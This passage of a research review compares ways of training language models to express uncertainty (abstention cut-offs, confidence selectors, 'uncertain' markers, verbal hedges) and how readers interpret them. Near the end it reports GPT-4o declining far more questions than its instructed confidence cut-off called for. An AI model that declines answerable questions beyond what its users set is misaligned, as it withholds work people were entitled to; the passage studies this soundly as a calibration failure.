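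Without the line, raising *t* lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On up to 40% of questions, a model made decisions that no fixed estimate could explain, such as declining at a low cut-off and answering at a higher one. The 91% figure alone would have made these models look very careful.

Poor self-knowledge is not the only cause. In another test, Moon showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The model only had to compare that probability with a cut-off. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the cut-off. Even a model that applied the rule gradually, instead of switching sharply at the cut-off, could score about 0.22.

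These models' stated confidence is also only loosely related to whether they answer or abstain. Moon asked each model for its confidence in a separate turn. The models answered questions where this confidence was above the cut-off only about 6 percentage points more often than questions where it was below, and the difference was no longer detectable with a grader that matched answers as strings. So a model that abstains on a question may not have stated low confidence on it, and training one behaviour may leave the other unchanged.

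Finetuning on decisions at two cut-offs didn't teach OLMo 3 7B to follow new cut-offs consistently. With four cut-offs in training, it answered less often as the cut-off *t* rose, but it failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule in its training data closely enough.

Larger models respond to stated penalties somewhat better, but not well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. None abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although each got at least 6% of them wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with the highest penalty. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Moon cites a more recent test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as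 the cut-off rose, but all four scored worse at cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.9 than a model that always abstains.

### A separate judge of the answers

A program can compare a confidence with a cut-off perfectly, so a developer can leave that step to the program and train only the confidence. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B:

1. The original model answers each training question four times, and a program checks the answers against a key.
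2. A second copy of the model, with a small set of additional weights, learns to predict from the question and an answer whether the answer is right.
3. A logistic regression on 500 other questions corrects its predictions.
4. For a new question, the original model writes an answer, and the program shows it only if the corrected prediction is above the cut-off.

They compared the second copy, which they call a selector, with a filter that takes less compute. The filter uses the probability, corrected in the same way, that the original model assigns to "True" when asked about its answer. Both scored the same answers, so the comparison isolates the quality of the confidence estimates.

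| | Cut-off | Filter: questions answered | Filter: wrong answers | Selector: questions answered | Selector: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

Averaged over both cut-offs, the selector answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 14.5% among the answers shown, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for the filter. At the lower cut-off, the selector answered about as many questions as the filter, with fewer errors. At the higher one, it answered a fifth of the questions, while the filter answered only two of 2,000.

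On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector was badly overconfident. A third of the answers it rated above 85% were wrong, and always abstaining would have scored better. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its correction came from TriviaQA and didn't fit NQ-Open. Strict grading exaggerates the problem somewhat. A hand check of 150 responses from the two datasets found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. After the checked labels were corrected, the selector still led on TriviaQA but was not shown to beat always abstaining on NQ-Open.

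Moon found the same weakness in a cut-off applied outside the model. Raising such a cut-off can never make the model answer more questions. The cut-off clearly beat the "I abstain" wording at *t* = 0.5 when its correction was fitted on the test questions, but did worse than that wording at *t* = 0.75 when the correction was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA.

Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself to abstain, in four versions with three runs each. The best version answered 27.6% of TriviaQA questions with a 22.1% error rate, worse than the selector on both measures. This doesn't settle which approach is better, because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and the abstaining models on only 504. The differences between the four versions also changed sign between runs. In one comparison, making the penalty depend on the stated cut-off helped in two runs and hurt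 in the third. So gaps of one to four points between single runs, like some of those in the comparison with RLCR, deserve little weight.

A developer could print the selector's probability beside the answer, and it would look the same to a reader as a stated confidence. Unlike a model trained to state its confidence, the selector needs a second pass over every answer, but it leaves the answers unchanged. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR matched or outperformed a second model at judging answers. Terven and colleagues did not train a model to state its confidence, so their results can't confirm or contradict that finding.

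### A number at the end or a marker on the way

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on factual questions. One version states a confidence after its answer and learns from the same reward as RLCR. The other inserts an "uncertain" marker wherever its reasoning seems unreliable, then still gives an answer. The marker version learns from these rewards:

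| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Beyond two markers, each additional one costs half a point, so the model can't mark every sentence for free.

This reward implies a cut-off for using the marker. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, it earns 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 7*q* − 2, on average without the marker and 3.5*q* with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when *q* is below about 0.57. An earlier version of the reward gave 1 point for a right answer with a marker and −1 for a wrong answer without one, which puts the cut-off at 0.2. As expected, the model trained with that version used the marker less, in 40% of its responses instead of 57.5%. A developer who trains a marker thus sets one cut-off for all readers through the choice of reward, perhaps without noticing.

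#### Results for the stated number

After training, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating "36%" would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

The low ECE partly depends on mixing different kinds of questions. On TriviaQA, the trained model's average confidence was about 48% and its accuracy was 68%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its average confidence was about 44% and its accuracy was 28%. The paper also gives inconsistent ECEs for 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.036 in one table and 0.164 in another, each for 500 questions.

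Guo and colleagues also report a change in the kind of error the model makes. "Epistemic" errors, in which the model is wrong without signalling doubt, fell from 92.4% of all errors to 34.9%. But they define these errors as wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5, and training had lowered the average confidence from 0.87 to 0.40. The figure mostly restates that drop. (They also describe a judge model that classifies errors from the reasoning alone, but the percentages match the confidence bands exactly.)

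#### Results for the marker

The marker version's average accuracy over six question sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, mostly or entirely because the model finished more of its responses. It wrote its final answer line in 58.9% of cases before training and 99.9% afterwards. If every unfinished response counted as wrong, accuracy among finished responses went from about 30% to 28.5%. On the five question sets with results for both versions, the marker model's average accuracy after training was 31%, against 39% for the model that states its confidence as a number, although the two evaluations may have checked answers differently.

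Training did improve the model's marking of wrong answers, raising the share it marked from 46% to 82%. Guo and colleagues give these figures as 38.0% and 58.7%, but those are shares of all responses. The trained model also marked 36% of its right answers. In one case, it correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then added a marker because England had not won since.

Marked answers were right 15% of the time and unmarked ones 59% of the time, so unmarked answers still need checking. Treating the two labels as confidences of 15% and 59% gives a Brier score of 0.162, which is 20% lower (better) than the score from always stating the average accuracy as the confidence. The stated numbers scored 28% lower than the equivalent baseline for their own questions. This comparison is rough because the questions differed and the labels' confidences were again set using the results,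 but it favours numbers, as the five-claim example did.

The marker's advantage is that it shows where in a response the model is uncertain. Asked where the founder of the National Woman's Party was born, the trained model correctly named Alice Paul, then placed a marker where it could not supply her birthplace. Low confidence stated at the end would not show which of the two steps had failed. Guo and colleagues found that the first marker appeared anywhere from the beginning to the end of a response, so the model had not simply learned to add one before the answer.

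#### Both signals on the same questions

Guo and colleagues came closest to a direct test by using each signal to decide when to search for more information. The model first answered 500 questions from each of five datasets without help. If the signal indicated doubt about an answer, a program retrieved relevant text and the model answered that question again.

| | Exactly right | Questions with a search |
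|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| Search when the marker appears | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 41.6% | 48.1% |

The two signals led to almost the same accuracy, but the stated confidence needed fewer searches. (The five dataset scores for stated confidence average 43.6%, not 41.6%, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, the marker triggered a search for 94% of the questions, which is close to always searching.

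Training had also changed how the two models answer, and the table doesn't separate that effect from the choice of when to search, so the large lead over "always search" doesn't show how good the signals are by themselves. The comparison between number and marker has the same problem, since each signal comes from a different model with different answers. That comparison also doesn't test the marker's main advantage, because the search starts only after the response is finished.

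#### What the training changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the internal activity of each trained model with that of the original. CKA is 1 when two sets of activity patterns have the same geometry and lower when they differ. At the tokens where the model states its confidence, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. At the markers, it fell progressively in the later layers. The weights had changed by similar amounts in similar places in both models, so the size of the update doesn't explain the difference.

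They interpret this to mean that the original model already had a weak internal signal of confidence, which training made easier to read out, while the marker required a new internal state. The layer-by-layer predictions fit the first part of this interpretation. In the original model, both right and wrong answers ended up with a high confidence number, but after training, many wrong answers ended up with a low one.

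Another test suggests that the model builds up its confidence during the reasoning rather than when it writes the number. Replacing the internal activity at the confidence digit hardly changed the output, while replacing it at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because each replacement affected a single token. The difference between number and marker could also come partly from the training procedure, since the marker model went through supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning.

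### Comparisons still missing

All these comparisons use questions with one short answer, where omission is the same as abstention. Nobody has compared HALT, which removes fragments from long answers, with a model that states a confidence for each fragment. A good test would start from one pretrained model, one set of its drafts and one evaluator's verdicts on every fragment. Several copies of the model would learn to omit doubtful fragments, each at a different level of caution. Another copy would learn to mark doubtful fragments, and another would learn to write a numerical confidence after each fragment. The researchers would choose cut-offs for these numbers on held-out prompts, then compare how complete the answers are at the same level of correctness.

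As in HALT, the program would delete single claims from a biography but end a calculation at the first step below the cut-off. The number after each calculation step should therefore give the chance that everything up to that point is right. The prompts should also list the facts wanted, as UNCLE does, so that no copy can gain by adding doubtful material or stating only easy facts.

Marks and numerical confidence also need to be compared on identical answers. A developer could freeze the answers, as Rewarding Doubt does, and train one copy of the model to mark doubtful fragments and another to rate its confidence numerically. Any difference would then come from the signal, not the quality of the answers. None of the experiments above trains a model to hedge. A third copy trained to do so would show how much information is lost when words replace numbers.

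The comparison between RLCR and Reinforced Hesitation would be worth repeating on the medical questions, with several runs per method and a correction for the stated confidence. On the maths problems, one abstaining model could serve most readers about as well as a stated confidence could. But on the medical questions, a model trained for one reader was useless or harmful to another, and it is still unknown whether a stated confidence would have served both.

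## How readers take hedges, marks and omissions

Training a model to state calibrated probabilities doesn't help a reader who sees "60%" and still treats the claim as fact. Hedges add a further difficulty because the reader must first turn a word into a probability, and different readers assign different probabilities to the same word.

### What "likely" means to people

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines published surveys to estimate the average probability that people assign to each of 115 phrases. "Very likely" averages 0.85, "likely" 0.66, "possible" 0.46 and "unlikely" 0.20. Individual answers vary widely. In one of the surveys, from 1982, a quarter of respondents put "likely" at 0.55 or lower, and another quarter put it at 0.85 (the average for "very likely") or higher. If a wrong claim does readers three times as much harm as a right one does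 good, they do best to rely on a claim only when its probability of being right is above 0.75. When a model tells such readers that a claim is "likely", some will rely on it and others won't, although their stakes are the same.

The wording of a claim affects how probable even an average reader takes it to be. Such a reader takes "It is likely that she studied in Copenhagen" to mean a probability of 0.66 that she studied there. "It is unlikely that she studied anywhere but Copenhagen" raises the probability to 0.80, because "unlikely" is further from the middle of the scale than "likely".

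The human averages for "almost certain" (0.92), "unlikely" (0.20) and "doubtful" (0.25) fall inside the ranges for which Chaudhry and colleagues taught their models to use those phrases or close equivalents. This suggests that an average reader would take the phrases roughly as intended, but many individual readers would not.

In the hedged biography of Tora Lindvik, replacing percentages with words makes readers' probabilities less accurate. On average, people read "almost certainly", "very likely" and "probably" as 0.92, 0.85 and 0.68. If they average several hedges in one statement, as Duan and colleagues assume, they read "may have died in Tromsø, but this is unlikely" as 0.35, well above the model's 0.20. The Brier score of the five claims is then 0.143, compared with 0.115 for the percentages. Disagreement between readers raises the average reader's Brier score further, because that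 score also includes the variance of the readings. If people differ about "probably" as much as they did about "likely", this adds roughly 0.02.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings for whole sentences instead of isolated phrases. They had four large models write hedged answers to 200 questions, sampled 10,000 of the answers, and paid five people per answer to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Some raters were careless, giving 100 to sentences that declined to answer, so the researchers discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level of confidence. This left only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The screening removes honest disagreement as well as careless answers, so the remaining ratings describe a typical reader well but are little help in judging how much readers differ.

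### The same words from a model

A model's use of a phrase can also differ from the human average. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of hedges and some examples, and told it to use the hedges in its answers. They then fitted the value for each phrase that best predicted which answers were right. The table compares the values fitted on SciQ's science questions with the human averages.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, fitted to its accuracy |
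|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

If these figures are right, a reader should trust GPT-4o more when it writes "I think" than when it writes "very likely". This may be because GPT-4o got most of these questions right and used its strongest phrases freely, so any weaker phrase was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

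The exact numbers deserve little weight, though. They are not GPT-4o's stated interpretations of the phrases, and a long-run accuracy of exactly 0 for "likely" is hard to believe. Several phrases share the same value, which suggests few examples per phrase or a rescaling of the results. The fitting procedure also pulls the values of similar phrases together, measuring similarity by shared runs of three characters or three words. If it uses characters, "likely" counts as more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely".

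The broader result is more convincing. When Duan and colleagues scored answers using the values people assign to hedges, the hedges ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.41, so a person who read its hedges in the usual way would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more. Fitting the values to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.6. Readers can't refit the values in their heads for every model they use, but a developer can finetune the model to use hedges as people do.

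To do that, the developer needs a way to score hedges as a person would. Tao and colleagues compared several automatic scorers with their screened human ratings. GPT-5 with a direct prompt had a root mean squared error of about 14 points out of 100. With the prompt that Yona and colleagues used to measure decisiveness, the error was about 17 points. A small network trained on some of the human ratings had an error of only 7 points, at almost no cost, but it had the advantage of learning from the same raters and the same screening. Errors of this size make it hard to interpret small differences in the faithfulness scores of hedging models.

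Tao and colleagues used the small network to compare hedges with stated numbers from models that had not been finetuned to express uncertainty. On NQ-Open, GPT-5 mini's hedges had a lower ECE than its numbers (0.21 against 0.32), but also a lower AUROC (0.60 against 0.74). The pattern was the same on PopQA. The hedges sounded less overconfident overall, but were less useful for identifying which answers to doubt.

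### A phrase as a spread of probabilities

Assigning one number to "maybe" ignores the disagreement between readers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, instead represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, which covers both the range one person has in mind and the differences between people. They fitted the distributions to surveys of 142 radiologists and of 123 other people, mostly students.

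Their example for "maybe" is the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 2, which has the density

*f*(*x*) = 6*x*(1 − *x*)

for probabilities *x* between 0 and 1. It is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. About 30% of the distribution lies between 0.4 and 0.6, 25% in each of the neighbouring fifths of the scale, and 10% in each of the outer fifths. To compute ECE with five bins, Wang and colleagues would therefore divide each "maybe" among all the bins in these proportions, instead of putting the whole claim in the middle one.

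Suppose a model attaches "maybe" to every claim, and half the claims are right. If "maybe" means exactly 0.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 and the Brier score is 0.25. If "maybe" is instead scored using the distribution of probabilities that readers assign to it, the ECE with many narrow bins is about 0.19, the average distance between 0.5 and a probability drawn from that distribution. The Brier score rises to 0.30 for the same reason. Both scores get worse even though the model chose the best available word. Writing "50%" would avoid both increases if readers take it literally.

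Verbal hedges are also harder than numbers to correct after training. A program can lower 0.70 to 0.65, but no English phrase means very slightly less likely than "maybe". Wang and colleagues therefore correct a writer by swapping phrases. They calculate how much each possible swap would change the calibration error, then look for the set of swaps that reduces it most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The result might be to replace 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe". The rule doesn't specify which 30%, so the program picks them at random. The swaps can therefore improve calibration, but not how well the phrases separate true claims from false ones.

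The first test of the method was on radiologists, using 2,662 chest X-ray reports from one hospital and treating a CT scan of the same patient as the truth. The radiologists tended to be underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with "likely". For edema, the recommended change was to replace some uses of "likely" and "present" with "may", which improved calibration on held-out reports. Nobody has tested whether radiologists would follow such advice.

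For language models, the choice of dictionary turned out to matter a great deal. The models chose from a list of phrases whose meanings came either from the survey of people or from GPT-4o itself:

| ECE of the phrases | SciQ: survey meanings | SciQ: GPT-4o's meanings | TruthfulQA: survey meanings | TruthfulQA: GPT-4o's meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
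| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that letting a model define its own phrases works better. By the measure in the table, it does. But people will read the phrases with their own meanings, so the survey columns are the better guide to what a reader would experience. (The two lists contain different phrases, which may explain part of the gap.)

### Finding a hedge for a given confidence

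Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start from a confidence and look for words that convey it. Their method, RALC, works on finished answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. Language models supply a list of hedges, and another model writes up to 20 sentences with each one, such as a hedged version of "It rains tomorrow".
2. Three small language models rate how confident each sentence sounds, and a program fits a beta distribution to the ratings for each hedge.
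3. For a new answer, the program estimates a confidence distribution, for instance from the agreement among 20 samples.
4. A correction learned from questions with known answers shifts the mean of this distribution but keeps its spread.
5. The program picks the 30 hedges with the closest means, then keeps the five whose whole distributions fit best.
6. A language model rewrites the answer using those five hedges as a guide.

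For example, if the corrected confidence in "Bergen" is 46.5%, step 5 would be to find phrases that readers take to mean about 46.5%, such as "possible", according to the human averages above.

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC with five open models on three question sets. When it used agreement between samples, RALC reduced the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59% if the correction came from the same question set, and by 30% to 62% if it came from another. It worked less well when the rewriting model was given the desired distribution without retrieved phrases, so the list of hedges helps.

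The hedges became only slightly better at identifying errors. The AUROC of the wording rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. ECE probably improved mostly because the answers no longer all sound certain, as with several of the training methods.

No person read the rewritten answers. The same three small models that rated the hedges in step 2 also judged these answers, so RALC has the same weakness as LACIE's simulated listener and the simulated reader in Band and colleagues' training. Yeh and colleagues compared their judges' ratings with the human ratings from Tao and colleagues and found a rank correlation of 0.85. But the judges' prompt included average human ratings from the same work, which makes the agreement less impressive.

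Yeh and colleagues also introduce a measure called faithfulness divergence. Despite its name, it compares an answer's wording with the truth, not with the model's internal confidence. It measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer is right, and gives more weight to interpretations that readers share. As a result, a confident-sounding wrong answer gets a better score if readers disagree about how confident it sounds. The Brier score penalizes the same disagreement, which seems better for a reader who has to make a decision.

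### Effects on trust

Most experiments with people measure how much they say they trust an answer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) comes closest to comparing marking with omission. In its online experiment, 148 participants each completed four question-answering tasks. The experiment compared a plain answer with four treatments based on estimates of which parts were factual: highlighting the doubtful parts, highlighting the factual parts, removing the doubtful parts, and making the doubtful parts vague.

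Participants trusted answers more when doubtful content was removed or made vague than when it was highlighted, and they did not rate these answers as lower in quality. This gives developers who want a trusted product a reason to omit doubtful content. Whether readers benefit depends on the uncertainty estimates behind the edits. If the estimates are good, the edited answer is more accurate and deserves more trust. But readers may trust an answer based on poor estimates just as much, because it looks equally clean and leaves them no doubtful passage to inspect. Do and Geyer measured trust and perceived quality, so their results can't show whether people relied on the right claims.

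Highlighting can increase trust. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) compared ways of displaying factuality scores in two experiments. Participants preferred a style that coloured every phrase according to its score. They found it easier to check than plain text, and seeing the scores increased their trust. An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), also found higher trust with all six designs it tested. Participants who had initially rated the answer as inaccurate trusted the model more after seeing the scores, while those who had rated it as accurate trusted it less. This exploratory result is weak evidence that the scores helped people adjust their trust, because people with extreme first ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time, whatever they see in between.

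*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a contrary result. In this large randomized experiment, participants rated search answers on seven-point scales, and some answers had highlights that showed the system's confidence. Both high-confidence and low-confidence highlights lowered trust, although one would expect high-confidence highlights to raise it. Perhaps any display of confidence reminds readers that the system can be wrong, whereas a colour for every phrase looks like a tool for checking, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

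Trust can also depend on things unrelated to uncertainty. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tested explanations attached to answers a model based on retrieved documents. Participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answers, and some ignored the explanations when they felt they knew the topic.

### Effects on decisions

More trust is an improvement only if the answer is more reliable than the reader assumed. Suppose a reader who looks up answers gets 60% of them right, and a hedge makes the reader do this instead of accepting the model's answer. If the model's hedged answers are right 40% of the time, hedging gains 20 right answers per 100. If they are right 80% of the time, it loses 20. A questionnaire would show that trust fell in both cases, so it doesn't measure whether the hedge helped.

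Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured both trust and decisions as 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search system and some without. The system either answered plainly or added a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with its answers, and more accurate in their own. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the gain in accuracy to less reliance on the system's wrong answers, though some of that reliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

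The study by Kim and colleagues is the best evidence here that hedges can help people decide, and it also shows that a hedge's wording matters, not just the probability it expresses. It doesn't show that any model hedges in the right places. Readers gain from doubting hedged answers only if enough of those answers are wrong, and a model that said "very likely" about its worst answers would produce different results. The study also didn't test percentages, marks on single claims or omissions, so we can't tell from it whether hedges work better than these alternatives.

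In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights facts in the question and the places where its answer uses them. The highlights helped people recognize right answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones. A possible remedy, untested on readers, is to show a confidence level for each highlight. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a separate model gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. It gave high ratings to 73.0% and 79.2%, respectively. If right and wrong answers have equally many highlights, about 70% of low-rated highlights come from wrong answers, but so do 48% of high-rated ones, so a high rating offers almost no reassurance.

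### What each treatment costs the reader

Percentages take effort to use. Someone reading the biography of Tora Lindvik has to choose a cut-off and compare it with five numbers, and a page of text might contain fifty. Both Wang and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues prefer words, partly because people are poor at reasoning with exact probabilities. That concern is fair, but translating words into probabilities also takes effort and adds errors. People who read Band and colleagues' paragraphs made fairly well-calibrated forecasts, which shows that readers can make good use of stated confidence.

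Hedges are easy to read, but a reader can misjudge them without noticing, for example by taking "likely" to mean a probability of 0.85 when the model uses it for 0.60.

Marks on right answers waste readers' time, and the problem grows as models improve. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and marks 82% of its wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, the marking rates of Guo and colleagues' marker model. Out of 100 answers, it would mark about 38, of which 34 would be right. A reader who checked all the marked answers would find four errors and might soon stop checking.

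Readers take the label "uncertain" to mean that a claim has about a 36% chance of being right, on average, according to the surveys that Duan and colleagues combined. That suits a model that marks only claims it seriously doubts. But if a developer trains a model to mark every claim it is less than 90% sure of, many marked claims will have an 80% chance of being right, and readers will dismiss information they could have used. If the developer has measured how often the model's marked claims are right on similar questions, a short note beside the answer giving that rate would make the label's meaning clear.

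Text that omits doubtful claims is the easiest to read, but its drawback is the hardest to notice. When a claim is missing, readers may assume there was nothing to say. For example, a doctor who reads a list of drug interactions could conclude that an unlisted interaction doesn't exist. A notice that names what is missing, as LoGU's admissions of uncertainty do, would prevent this mistake.

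## Whether verbalized uncertainty is harder to train

The claim that stated confidence is harder to train than omission is hard to find in print. It seems plausible because a model that states its confidence has to get a number right, rather than only decide which doubtful claims to leave out, but several of the reasons for it also apply to omission.

### Who makes the claim

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* would be a natural place to find the claim that verbalized uncertainty is harder to train, since the paper presents a method for omission and discusses the alternatives. Its related-work section mentions the confidence statements of Band and colleagues and the hedges of LACIE, but it doesn't describe either as harder to train. It distinguishes HALT from these methods because they keep the whole answer and qualify it, while HALT trains a model to give part of an answer.

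Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing this question in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. They want models to express uncertainty more as people do, and they call finetuning for fluent hedges "more technically challenging" than adding a number or a fixed phrase to an answer. This compares two forms of verbalized uncertainty and leaves out omission. Jiang and colleagues do compare abstention with hedging, but on usefulness rather than training difficulty. They note that abstention can withhold valuable information and that hedged answers are hard to use in later tasks.

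The claim is therefore mostly an inference from how the training works, and "harder" needs a definition. The most useful definition compares models trained from the same pretrained model on the same checked answers. Stated confidence is harder to train if it is further from what it should be after training than the omissions are from what they should be.

There is little evidence on whether hedges are harder to train. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty published since 2022. Among the methods in these papers, 61% use numbers and only 19% work hedges fluently into the answer. Most methods (78%) rely on prompting, and 14% rely on supervised finetuning. Few researchers train fluent hedges, perhaps because it is difficult, or perhaps because a program can read and score a number much more easily.

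### Training shows only right or wrong

Training data show only whether a claim was right, so the probability a model should state has to be estimated from many comparable claims. If ten claims each have a 60% chance of being right, the share that turns out right typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points. With a hundred such claims, the difference is typically about 5 points.

Omission starts from the same labels. HALT keeps a fragment if the pretrained model got it right, so lucky guesses end up in the training answers too. But omission needs less precise estimates of how likely a claim is to be right. If the cut-off is 0.7 and ten comparable claims each have a 95% chance of being right, at least seven will be right 99.9% of the time. Ten labels are therefore nearly always enough to show that the model should keep such claims, though they are too few to tell 95% from 85%.

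Near the cut-off, ten labels often give the wrong decision. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and each of ten claims has a 60% chance of being right. At least seven will be right 38% of the time, and training would then teach the model to keep claims that it should omit. This mistake lowers the score only slightly. A right claim adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 2.33, so keeping a claim with a 60% chance loses a third of a point on average. A 15-percentage-point error in a stated confidence also has little effect, adding only about 0.02 to the Brier score.

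So stated confidence needs more labels than omission, but the same kind. A scoring rule can use each right-or-wrong result directly, and training averages over thousands of them. People may only need to check a small number of answers. *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration* (Ni et al., 2026) used agreement between a model's own answers as a second training signal. It reports near-optimal results with 1,000 correctness labels, about 0.18% of full supervision. The method also did better on unseen MMLU tasks than calibration without the agreement signal.

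### One boundary or a whole scale

Suppose a model states 80%, 75%, 45%, 45% and 10% for the five claims about Tora Lindvik, when the right values are 95%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 20%. Every number is too low, but a cut-off of 0.7 still keeps the first two claims and drops the rest, as it would with the right values. A model trained to omit at 0.7 could have the same distorted confidence without its answers getting worse. The distortion matters only to a reader with a different cut-off. For example, a reader using 0.5 would lose the true claim about Copenhagen, whose right value is 60%.

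This is the best reason to think that stated confidence is harder to train, and it has some experimental support. In the comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues, when errors were heavily penalized, models trained to abstain at one penalty did better than models that stated their confidence, even when the best of five cut-offs was applied to the stated confidence.

Stated confidence is easier to repair, though. The distorted numbers above are still in the right order, so a developer can correct them using held-out questions, without further training. If a model omits too much, the developer has to train it again, because the omitted claims can't be recovered from its answers.

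A single boundary can also be hard to put in the right place. When Kumaran and colleagues gave several models the same instruction, which let them decline questions, Llama 3.1 70B declined 4% of the questions and the other models declined between 27% and 82%. They estimated that GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence, measured from its corrected token probabilities, was 77%, a cut-off nobody had asked it to use.

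They then told the models to answer only when their confidence was above a stated cut-off, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more as the cut-off rose, but it was far too cautious. The cut-off at which it declined half the time was roughly

cut-off = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction would have a cut-off equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o instead reached the halfway point at a cut-off of only 46%, and at 100% confidence the formula gives 82%. The multiplier was close to the ideal of 1 for DeepSeek (1.05), but it was 1.49 for Qwen 80B and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

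How often Gemma declined also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, it declined less than 5% of the questions until the cut-off reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a cut-off of 100%. These results come from prompting, and finetuning can set one boundary between answering and declining more reliably. But they show that a general ability to omit answers below whatever confidence level the reader wants is no easier to get than a good confidence scale.

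### Training text that discourages doubt

Pretraining gives a model habits of expression unrelated to its confidence. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several kinds of text and found that 100% is unusually common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who are completely certain, while 50% is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Phrases of certainty and doubt also vary by type of text, so a model may learn where "50%" usually appears before it learns which claims it suits.

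Finetuning data can also push models towards confident wording. In three of the four instruction datasets that Ulmer and colleagues examined, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it. This evidence is modest, because most of the phrases in three of the datasets were neutral or ambiguous. Ulmer and colleagues also cite more direct evidence on human preferences. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer, gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases. Training a language model on such scores could teach it to drop "probably" even when the word fits.

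Preference training seems to harm the calibration of confidence stated as a number less than that of fluent hedges. Ulmer and colleagues also cite Tian and colleagues, who found that such training worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved that of stated numbers. This fits the view that fluent hedges are the hardest form of verbalized uncertainty to train.

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether models favor the same expressions of uncertainty as the text collections. They ranked phrases and percentages by how often they appeared in the collections and in commercial models' answers, then measured the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.33 and 0.53 for phrases and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. They couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those collections, so the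 result shows similarity but not what caused it.

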